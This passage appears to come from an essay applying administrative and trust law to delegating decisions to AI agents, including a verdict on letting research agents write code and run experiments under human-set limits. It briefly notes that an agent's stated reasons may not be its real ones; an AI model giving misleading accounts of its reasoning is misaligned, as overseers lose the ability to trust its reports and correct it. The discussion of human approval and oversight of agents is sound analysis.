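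The model also relies on an agent's stated reasons, which are not always its real ones. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings will eventually let people learn more about its reasons than courts can learn about an official's. Until then, Leila should treat an agent's explanation as an argument to check against the evidence.

Administrative law cannot replace the line drawn by trust law when a settlor or donor chose particular people to distribute money. Agencies routinely distribute benefits under general standards, but Ruth wanted Daniel and Priya to decide. Caputo also calls the analysis preliminary, partly because the doctrine is changing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws those agencies administer.

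### Verdict on the research agents

An AI company may let agents write code, run experiments and check one another's work within limits people set. If the company holds its powers for others, people should approve how a new model is meant to behave, decide which models get authority over research, and approve any expansion of agents' access.

The criteria work badly here because they depend on whom a company says it acts for. They are much stricter if it says the public than if it says its shareholders, although the same model could do the same damage in both cases. A company that wants to delegate more therefore has a reason to say it acts for its shareholders. For decisions that could seriously harm outsiders, Caputo's conditions are a better starting point, with someone outside the company checking that it meets them.
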